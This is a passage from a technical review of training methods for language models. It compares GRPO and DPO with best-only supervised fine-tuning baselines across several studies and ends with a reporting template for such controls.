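The doubled arm is an imperfect match for two rounds. It drew its additional pairs from the same 30 solutions per problem, so it must have repeated some text. Each round also had a limit of 5,000 updates of 16 pairs, or 80,000 pairs. If the same limit applied to the doubled arm, it could not have finished one pass over its roughly 115,000 pairs.

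The experiment has no multi-round SFT arm. Best-only training can also keep improving over repeated rounds, as the earlier calculation showed, so the gap between 81.1% and 65.2% is not a residual gain. The amount of data also changed between rounds. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model no longer gave any wrong answers to many of the questions.

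### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Most of the later experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and scores each of them. It then calculates an advantage for each answer,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

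where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. A limit on how far any token's probability can move in one step keeps the updates small.

In the experiments below, a program assigns the score by comparing the final answer with the known correct one. The score measures correctness, not human preference, so two correct answers get the same score even if one is better written.

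If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six are correct, the advantages are about 0.58 for correct answers and −1.73 for wrong ones. GRPO therefore puts the most weight on rare successes and rare failures. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the update.

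GRPO and rejection sampling are closer than they look. The probability that a model answers a prompt correctly has the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta P_\theta(\text{correct}\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is correct}\}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average update from SFT on correct answers sampled from the current model. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) makes the same point by describing rejection sampling as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0. Because the probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer sum to one, lowering the probability of wrong answers has the same average effect as raising the probability of correct ones.

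With unlimited fresh samples, training on only the correct answers, only the wrong ones, or both would move the model in the same direction for a given prompt. In practice, the methods have only a few samples per prompt, often make several updates on the same samples, and weight prompts and tokens differently. If the samples come from an older model, the directions are no longer the same, and SFT pulls the model towards the older model's correct answers.

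### GRPO against SFT on the same prompts

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) directly compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, giving both the same prompts and the same checking program. Each task is a chain of operations on a range of integers. One hard problem is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones that are divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the median (652). Chaudhry trained a small set of parameters added to Qwen3-4B-Base instead of the whole network.

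There were three sets of training prompts. The easy set has 100 problems that the base model solved at least six times in eight attempts. The mixed set has 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems. The curated set keeps the 73 mixed problems that the base model solved between one and seven times in eight, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that are all right or all wrong.

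For SFT, the base model wrote 192 answers to each prompt before training began, and the correct ones became the training data. GRPO used 300 updates, each with eight new answers to each of eight prompts. With 100 prompts, each method therefore drew 19,200 samples. The table shows the counts and the accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three seeds. The base model scores 67.3%.

| Arm | Samples drawn | Samples used | Training tokens | Updates | Accuracy |
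|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, easy | 19,200 | 13,834 | 47.2 million | 6,920 | 65.9% |
| GRPO, easy | 19,200 | 19,200 | 12.4 million | 300 | 74.3% |
| SFT, mixed | 19,200 | 7,961 | 15.9 million | 1,992 | 69.6% |
| GRPO, mixed | 19,200 | 19,200 | 23.0 million | 300 | 78.8% |
| SFT, curated | 14,016 | 6,653 | 13.4 million | 1,664 | 66.9% |
| SFT, curated, three rounds | 14,016 | 7,828 | 16.7 million | 1,963 | 70.1% |
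| GRPO, curated | 19,200 | 19,200 | 20.6 million | 300 | 77.8% |

GRPO leads single-round SFT by 10.9 points on the curated prompts, but it also drew about 5,200 more samples. It still leads by 8.4 points on the easy prompts and 9.2 on the mixed ones, where both methods drew the same number of samples. This suggests that the extra samples were not the main reason for its lead on the curated prompts.

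Chaudhry deliberately left tokens and updates unmatched, because learning from failures is part of what distinguishes GRPO. On the easy prompts, SFT trained on almost four times as many tokens as GRPO and made 23 times as many updates, yet it scored below the base model. More tokens or updates therefore cannot explain GRPO's lead there. The "samples used" column also overstates how many samples GRPO learned from, because a group provides no learning signal when all eight answers get the same score. On the mixed prompts, the share of such groups rose from under 30% early in training to between 61% and 70% at the end.

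The tuning favoured the SFT baseline. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for SFT on each prompt set, 27 runs in total, but used a single GRPO recipe adapted from earlier work. The SFT search used only 100 validation problems, so a score near 65% has a standard error of almost 5 points. The search probably ruled out very bad settings but could not reliably identify the best one.

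### Which predictions held

Chaudhry registered the hypotheses and predictions in September 2026, before the first training run. As predicted, SFT scored 3.7 points higher when trained on mixed prompts than on easy ones. Chaudhry also predicted that SFT on the curated prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage, because it would train on the prompts GRPO can learn from. Instead, SFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the curated prompts than on the full mixed set.

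The third prediction was that GRPO would keep a modest lead on the curated prompts, but its lead was large. Although the registered plan called for equal sampling budgets in this comparison, the experiment did not achieve them. The comparisons with equal budgets came after Chaudhry had seen the test results. All the comparisons agree in direction, but none was both registered in advance and matched on samples drawn.

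SFT failed mostly because it did not improve on the base model at all. Unlike the pairwise choices in the earlier worked example, a correctness check can discard every wrong answer, so SFT's optimum is 100% on every training prompt with at least one correct sample. The optimum therefore does not explain the failure. More likely, what SFT learned from so few prompts did not carry over to new ones.

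The mix of training samples may have made this worse. Hard problems were 34% of the mixed prompts but supplied only 7% of the correct answers that SFT trained on. GRPO drew eight answers per prompt, regardless of difficulty. On the hard test problems, the base model scored 29.0%, the single-round SFT arms between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO arms between 40.7% and 58.0%. Chaudhry acknowledges that limiting the number of answers per prompt might have produced a stronger baseline.

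Drawing new samples also helped. The three-round arm, which used answers from the latest model in its second and third rounds, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%, leaving a gap of 7.7. The 30% is a loose estimate because this arm also made more updates and used more samples than single-round SFT. Testing the same model on a different machine could also change its accuracy by as much as 2.3 points.

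GRPO's answers were often longer than SFT's, and any answer that reached 4,352 tokens counted as wrong. This put GRPO at a disadvantage on the main test. Even if every cut-off SFT answer had been right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a harder test with larger ranges and more steps, 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers reached the limit, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that test.

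### Rewards that ignore correctness

Two control runs repeated GRPO on the mixed prompts but replaced the correctness reward. One rewarded answers at random, and the other rewarded any complete answer in the right format. Accuracy was 47.7% with the random reward and 63.7% with the format reward, both below the base model's 67.3%. With the same seed, the correctness reward reached 78.7%. All three runs drew 19,200 samples and made 300 updates, so this amount of training on the task does not raise accuracy by itself.

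The random reward works much like shuffled preference labels, except that here it made the model worse. The correctness check improved on the base model by 11.4 points, so the 31.0-point gap between the correct and random rewards overstates its benefit.

Formatting explains more of the improvement on other measures. The main test uses greedy decoding. With random sampling, the base model was right 42.5% of the time, the SFT arms 51.2% to 58.5% and the format-only run 60.3%. The format-only run also scored 93.2% on GSM8K, compared with 88.0% for the base model and 92.7% to 93.3% for the GRPO arms. GRPO's improvement on GSM8K could therefore have come entirely from learning to present an answer. A best-only baseline would not have revealed this possibility, although each control had only one seed.

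### Studies that resample throughout training

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found a much smaller gap. In every iteration, the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 prompts from a collection of about 860,000 maths problems. One arm, RAFT, used SFT on the correct answers only.

Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT, RAFT++ (an improved version of RAFT) and GRPO, and tuned every method. RAFT raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three maths tests from 23.6% to 52.3%, while RAFT++ reached 56.1% and GRPO 56.3%. On a smaller Llama model, GRPO led RAFT++ by 0.8 points.

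RAFT++ corrects for samples that have become slightly out of date. Each batch of answers is used for several updates, but the model changes after the first. RAFT++ weights each token by how much its probability has changed since the answer was generated, and limits the effect of large changes. The 3.8-point gain for the Qwen model suggests that out-of-date samples can weaken a best-only baseline even when the model generates new ones in every iteration.

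RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, so a shorter experiment could have favoured it. Its answers then became less varied and its progress slowed. But some wrong answers harmed a simpler reinforcement-learning method. Dropping prompts whose answers were all wrong improved that method more than any other single change Xiong and colleagues tested. GRPO ignores such prompts automatically.

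*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO with a correctness check is nearly the same as repeated fine-tuning on filtered samples. If every token gets an equal share of the answer's advantage and the limits on the updates have no effect, GRPO's gradient is a weighted sum of terms that make correct answers more likely and terms that make wrong ones less likely. The paper's simplified method gives both kinds of term equal weight.

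They call this supervised fine-tuning, but it uses rejected outputs, so it is not a best-only baseline. They also ran one version with only the correct answers and another with only the wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Model and task | GRPO | Correct and wrong | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
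| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 | 0.0 |

Every method drew five answers per prompt. Training on both kinds of answer usually comes close to GRPO, as the theory suggests. Training on only the best answers is less consistent. On Countdown, it beats GRPO by 6.3 points with the smaller model and trails it by 17.9 points with the larger one. These are single scores, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

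### Training only on the mistakes

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the effects of training on correct and wrong answers in more detail. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight new answers to each prompt in a batch. One arm only raised the probability of correct answers, and another only lowered the probability of wrong ones. The table shows how often the model solved a test problem in one attempt and how often at least one of 256 attempts succeeded.

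| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong only | 75.7 | 96.9 |

How strong the best-only baseline looks depends on how many attempts are allowed per problem. With one attempt, the best-only arm produces 83% of GRPO's gain, and on two smaller sets of competition problems it scores higher than GRPO. With 256 attempts, it falls 5.7 points below the base model because it has lost some of the less common ways to reach a correct answer.

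The difference in variety comes from how each update moves probability between tokens. Raising the probability of a sampled correct answer takes probability from all the alternatives, including other correct answers. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer moves it to the alternatives, with more going to those the model already favours. Both updates raise accuracy on average, but with few samples, raising the probability of correct answers can narrow the model to the ones it happened to sample.

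Zhu, Xia and colleagues point out that both arms trained on fewer samples per batch than GRPO. Once the model is right about three-quarters of the time, the wrong-only arm uses about two of every eight answers, yet it almost matches GRPO. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) similarly reports that, during one phase of training, an additional wrong example improved accuracy up to ten times as much as an additional correct one. Two arms can therefore get different amounts of information from the same number of samples.

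### Why the results disagree

The table sets the best-only arms beside GRPO. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Training prompts | New samples for SFT | Correct only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry, curated | 73 | None after the start | 66.9 | 77.8 |
| Chaudhry, curated | 73 | Twice | 70.1 | 77.8 |
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen | Up to 860,000 | Every iteration | 56.1 | 56.3 |
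| Zhu, Xia and colleagues, MATH | 7,500 | Every iteration | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| Samineni and colleagues, 1.5B, GSM8K | 7,500 | Every iteration | 75.0 | 78.2 |
| Samineni and colleagues, 1.5B, Countdown | 8,000 | Every iteration | 53.6 | 71.4 |

Frequent resampling is one plausible reason for the smaller gaps. It keeps SFT close to the gradient of accuracy, and even two refreshes helped in Chaudhry's experiment. This explanation is also consistent with the near-tie between SFT and online DPO in general assistants, although only the rejected outputs were new there.

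Resampling cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest gap in the table comes from an experiment that resampled throughout. Zhu, Xia and colleagues found another exception when they trained Qwen3-4B without its usual long reasoning. The best-only arm failed to improve the model, while GRPO and the wrong-only arm both reached about 94% on MATH. The researchers suggest that training on correct answers reinforced the model's current way of answering and left its stronger reasoning unused.

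The number of prompts may matter as much. Chaudhry trained the SFT arms for four or eight passes over answers to at most 100 problems, which encourages memorisation. Xiong and colleagues had drawn about 410,000 samples after 100 iterations, more than 20 times as many as any of Chaudhry's arms, and these came from a far wider range of problems.

Difficulty is a third possible explanation. Best-only training has little to learn from when correct answers are rare, and GRPO's advantage in the counting task was largest on hard problems. But the smaller Qwen model did better on Countdown when trained on correct answers alone, so difficulty does not explain every result.

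Two more arms on Chaudhry's 73 curated prompts would help separate these explanations. One would train only on correct answers but draw new samples at each of the 300 updates, which would test resampling without changing the number of prompts. The other would train on both correct and wrong answers from the base model's original samples, which would test the value of the wrong answers without resampling. Chaudhry did not run either arm, so the 7.7 points that remain after three rounds of SFT could come from wrong answers, fresher samples, GRPO's higher learning rate or GRPO's additional draws.

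## How do papers report these controls?

Six of the nine papers compared here have a best-only baseline, but only two of those showed its outputs to human judges. Unlike the MAPLE translation study, none of the nine has separate reference-only and best-only arms. The set is illustrative, not a survey, so these counts do not estimate how common the controls are.

Three of the papers date from 2023: the original DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues, the summarisation study by Zhao and colleagues, and *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), which trained a small chat model on other models' answers. Three more introduced new losses. *LIRE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains on lists of scored answers, and *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) adds a comparison of odds to SFT. *SimPO* (2024) compares the average log-probability per token of two answers and does not use a frozen starting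 model.

The other three are more recent. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five public preference datasets. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trains GPT-2, which is very small by current standards, to recognise paraphrased questions. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes HyPO, a variant of DPO.

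### Nine papers side by side

The entries describe each paper's principal experiments.

| Paper | Baseline and its name | Where it appears | What is matched | Separate tuning | Seeds or intervals | In the human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Best-only, "Preferred-FT" | Main comparison | Prompts, chosen outputs | Seeds only, in one task | Several seeds in that task | No |
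| Zhao and colleagues | Best-only, "continue SFT on filtered data" | Ablation | Feedback data or sampling method | None described | None | Yes |
| Tunstall and colleagues | Best-only, "dSFT-2" | Ablation | Prompts, passes | None described | Standard errors on one test | No such evaluation |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues | Best-only, "SFT" | Main table | Prompts, passes | None described | None in the main table | Yes |
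| Hong and colleagues | Best-only, "SFT" | Main tables | Prompts, chosen outputs | One setting | Standard deviations over three rounds | No such evaluation |
| *SimPO* | None; "SFT" is the starting model | | | | | |
| Djuhera and colleagues | None; "SFT" is the starting model | | | | | |
| GPT-2 study | Reference-only and best-only coincide, "SFT only" | Main table | Prompts, correct labels | No search described | Single runs | No such evaluation |
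| HyPO paper | None; an appendix adds an SFT term to DPO | | | | | |

Papers use the label "SFT" for two different models. In *LIRE* and *ORPO*, it is a model trained on the chosen outputs, though *LIRE* only implies this in describing its main experiment. In *SimPO*, it is the model before any training on preference data. Comparing the "SFT" row in *SimPO* with those in the other two papers therefore means comparing a starting point with a control.

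Token and update counts are the least well controlled. None of the six papers with a baseline reports matching either one.

### What the baselines scored

Five of the six papers give exact scores for the best-only arm. In the two Zephyr rows, the starting model scored higher than the best-only arm, so the residual gain is measured against the starting model.

| Experiment and measure | Start | Best-only | Preference learning | Residual gain |
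|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, human quality rating | 3.10 | 3.32 | 3.82 | 0.50 |
| Tunstall and colleagues, MT-Bench | 6.64 | 6.19 | 7.00 | 0.36 |
| Tunstall and colleagues, AlpacaEval | 85.65 | 78.54 | 86.07 | 0.42 |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues, dialogue win rate | | 62.89 | 76.50 | 13.61 |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues, summarisation win rate | | 38.95 | 70.15 | 31.20 |
| Hong and colleagues, Phi-2 on AlpacaEval | | 48.37 | 71.80 | 23.43 |
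| GPT-2 study, accuracy | 89.87 | 89.87 | 90.05 | 0.18 |

Rafailov and colleagues reported Preferred-FT's results mainly in charts. In their 2023 summarisation experiment, Preferred-FT, DPO and PPO (a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a learned reward) started from the same SFT model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on the starting model.

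The tuning was less even in a task where the model continued film reviews in a positive tone. Rafailov and colleagues tried four values of $\beta$ for DPO and four distance limits for PPO, but varied only the random seed for Preferred-FT. Preferred-FT has no $\beta$ to tune, and they tested every model every 100 updates, so the results cover different training lengths. A different learning rate could still have improved Preferred-FT.

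In the DPO paper's human study, volunteers compared PPO's summaries with those from DPO and from the starting model. DPO beat PPO 58% of the time, and the starting model did so 43% of the time. When GPT-4 was the judge, using the prompt from the main results, the win rates were 54% and 32%, a gap of 22 points rather than 15. The human study didn't include Preferred-FT, so nobody knows how much of the 15-point gap it would have closed.

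Zhao and colleagues included their best-only baseline in the human evaluation. For each of 100 documents, raters saw the reference summary and summaries from the starting model, from SFT on the best of eight samples, and from the preference method. They picked the preference method's summary as the best 73% of the time, and the starting model's and the best-only model's 5% each. In the quality ratings, however, the best-only model achieved 31% of the preference method's gain. A four-way vote can hide a middling system because it records only first choices, so a system that always came second would get no votes.

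The preference method's summaries were also about a third longer than the baseline's. To control for this difference, Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, and the preference method still did better.

In the Zephyr ablation, Tunstall and colleagues first ran SFT on UltraChat, then trained on UltraFeedback with either DPO or more SFT on the top-ranked answers. The additional SFT lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.1 points, nearly four standard errors, although they concluded that it did not affect performance. DPO scored only 0.42 points above the first-stage model, about a quarter of its standard error. The increase they call large is therefore large only in comparison with the model that the additional SFT had made worse.

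The settings listed in *Zephyr* may explain some of that decline. SFT's learning rate was 40 times DPO's, and each SFT update used 512 examples, compared with 32 for DPO. One pass over about 64,000 prompts would take at most 125 SFT updates and 2,000 DPO updates. The best-only arm also had only one pass, while the final Zephyr model had three DPO passes, which raised its scores to 7.34 and 90.60.

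In *LIRE*, the baseline does well enough to change how the other methods' results should be interpreted. On dialogue, PPO beat it by only 0.7 points, and PRO, the ranking method of Song and colleagues, trailed it by 3.6. Human judges preferred LIRE's answers to the baseline's 59% of the time, but to DPO's only 52%. The win rates in the table are less reliable, because one of the two reward models used to compute them also supplied the training scores.

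Hong and colleagues trained SFT for one pass over the data and ORPO for up to ten, keeping the ORPO version with the lowest validation loss. The 23-point gain for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, could therefore come partly from longer training. Their Llama 2 baseline produced answers that could not be scored. They take this as support for ORPO, but it could equally mean that the baseline needed different settings. In the code-completion study by Erfanian and colleagues, ORPO beat best-only SFT by no more than a point.

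The GPT-2 result has a simple mathematical explanation. The model chooses between two labels, and a pair consists of the correct label and the wrong one. If $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the model's raw scores for them, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log\sigma(z_w-z_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(z_w-z_l)\big).$$

The second formula follows the paper's version of DPO, which has no frozen starting model. At $\beta = 1$ the losses are identical, because with only two possible answers, the right one also identifies the wrong one, so the rejected label adds no information. DPO's lead of 0.18 points comes from a single run of each arm and amounts to about 73 of the 40,430 validation questions.

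### Comparisons that do not answer the question

**Only the starting model.** Djuhera and colleagues trained the same SFT models with DPO on each of the five datasets. All five raised the average score of both models in their main table. The largest gain for the Llama model, from 50.09 to 53.96, came from TuluDPO, the preference data of the Tülu 3 recipe. These results show which dataset works best with DPO under fixed settings, but not whether the gains came from the comparisons or the new text.

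Training on the code dataset raised the Llama model's HumanEval score from 57.9 to 70.7 and lowered its MMLU score from 62.3 to 60.0. Training on correct programs without any rejected ones could have the same effect. SFT on the dataset's chosen programs would test this explanation.

The main Zephyr table compares the final model with published systems that have different base models, SFT data and preference data. Zephyr scores 7.34 on MT-Bench, and MPT-Chat, an SFT model of the same size, scores 5.42. Zephyr's first-stage model already scored 6.64, so about 64% of the lead existed before any preference training.

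*ORPO* has a similar gap in its headline result. Its Mistral model scored 11.33% on AlpacaEval 2, slightly above Zephyr's 10.99%, but the table has no Mistral model trained with SFT on the same chosen answers. The paper's controlled comparisons use other models, most of them much smaller.

Comparing scores across papers can be misleading even when the training data are nominally the same. Both *SimPO* and the HyPO paper trained Mistral-7B with SFT on UltraChat and then DPO on UltraFeedback. Their DPO models scored 15.1% and 22.6%, respectively, on AlpacaEval 2 after adjusting for answer length. This 7.5-point difference is larger than the 6.4-point lead over DPO that *SimPO* reports for its own method. A best-only score copied from another paper could therefore be off by as much as the effect a researcher wants to measure.

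**An SFT term in the preference loss.** *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* includes a control that adds SFT on the chosen answers to DPO. At the best SFT weight, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 24.3% to 26.1%, while the ordinary win rate stayed at 21.9%. A basic version of HyPO reached 28.8% and 28.5%, respectively. This comparison is a useful test of whether HyPO does more than keep the chosen answers probable. But the pairwise term is present at every SFT weight, so the experiment cannot show how well training on the chosen answers alone would work.

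The same limitation applies to a test in *LIRE*. Adding SFT with a weight of 0.02 raised the win rate from 80.3% to 85.2%, while a weight of 0.03 gave 80.5%. Even if that peak is not due to chance, the test only shows that SFT can help when added to the preference loss. It does not show that SFT can replace that loss.

### When can a paper leave the control out?

Limited compute is rarely a good reason to leave out an SFT control at the scale of these experiments. According to Hong and colleagues, DPO needs four forward passes per pair, two through the trained model and two through the frozen one. SFT on the chosen output needs one. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, DPO uses the equivalent of eight forward passes per pair and SFT uses three. Tunstall and colleagues typically finished a training run in two to four hours on 16 graphics processors, so one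 more SFT run would have been feasible.

For ORPO and CPO, the control is even easier to add, because setting the weight of the pairwise term to zero gives the best-only baseline. A researcher who is already testing several weights needs to add only zero to the list.

Limited resources are a better reason to omit these baselines from human evaluations and large grids of experiments. Rafailov and colleagues had few volunteers, so each additional system would have left fewer judgements for the others. Djuhera and colleagues used five datasets and eight models, so a complete set of baselines would mean another 40 training runs. But baselines for just one or two models would still show whether the main result depends on the preference comparisons.

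A second defence is that SFT has already taught the model all it can. This holds if the earlier stage used the same prompts and outputs and further passes no longer help. The GPT-2 study comes close to meeting these conditions, since its SFT model was best after nine of ten passes over the data later used for DPO. But it tested only one pass beyond the best model, which is a short test of whether more SFT would help when the DPO stage had up to six passes.

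The defence fails when preference learning introduces new training data. Zephyr's first stage used UltraChat, so even complete convergence there wouldn't show how much the model could learn from SFT on UltraFeedback. Pan and colleagues' starting model had already been through extensive SFT, yet training on new top-rated answers almost tripled its AlpacaEval 2 score.

The best defence for omitting a best-only arm is that the paper only compares preference methods on the same pairs. *SimPO* tuned each of its competitors and gave them the same prompts, chosen outputs and rejected outputs. Extra data therefore cannot explain why SimPO beat DPO by 6.4 points with the Mistral base model, and a best-only arm would not change that ranking.

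But it could change what the ranking means. The starting model scored 8.4%, and the preference methods scored between 9.8% and 21.5%. If a best-only model had scored 12%, four of the nine methods would have had a negative residual gain. The defence applies to the claim that one method is better than another, but not to the claim that preferences caused the improvement over the starting model.

It also requires that the methods differ only in their loss. In the main HyPO table, HyPO leads DPO by 10.4 points with the Llama base model, but that version of HyPO uses a frozen model already trained with SimPO and adds a margin to the loss. Without these additions, the lead is 4.5 points. The larger figure includes the benefit of another model's preference training, even though both methods used the same pairs.

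### A reporting template

A short table can give readers the information they need. The example is an invented experiment in which DPO trains a model to summarise planning applications, and an automatic metric scores the summaries from 0 to 100.

| Item | What to report | Invented experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Earlier training, and whether more of it still helps | 7 billion parameters; SFT on 20,000 other summaries; another pass adds 0.1 points |
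| Preference data | Prompts, outputs, writers and selection rule | 6,000 applications with four model-written summaries each; a planner picks the best and the worst |
| Baselines | The exact text that each one trains on | Reference-only: the official summary. Best-only: the planner's favourite |
| Counts for DPO | Prompts, different outputs, output tokens, updates | 6,000; 12,000; 1.8 million; 94 |
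| Counts for each baseline | The same | 6,000; 6,000; 1.8 million; 188 |
| Tuning | Settings tried for each arm, and the data used to choose | Six per arm, including the number of passes; 500 validation applications |
| Scores | Every arm, with the number of seeds | Start 61.0; reference-only 62.1; best-only 64.2; DPO 66.0; three seeds each |
| Residual gain | Difference from the strongest baseline, with an interval | 1.8 points; 95% interval 0.7 to 2.9 |
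| Human evaluation | Preference learning against the strongest baseline | 300 applications; DPO preferred in 41%, best-only in 33%, no preference in 26% |

All the summaries average 150 tokens, and each update uses 64 prompts. DPO makes one pass over two summaries per application, while the baselines make two passes over one. The arms therefore match in prompts and tokens but differ in the number of updates and distinct summaries, and the table shows both differences.

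The researchers could report that DPO raised the score by 5.0 points in total and by 1.8 points more than SFT on the planner's favourites. They could not yet claim that people prefer DPO to the best-only model, because DPO's lead of 8 percentage points among the judges has a 95% interval from about −2 to 18. If the judgements kept the same proportions, about 1,100 applications would narrow the interval to 3 to 13.
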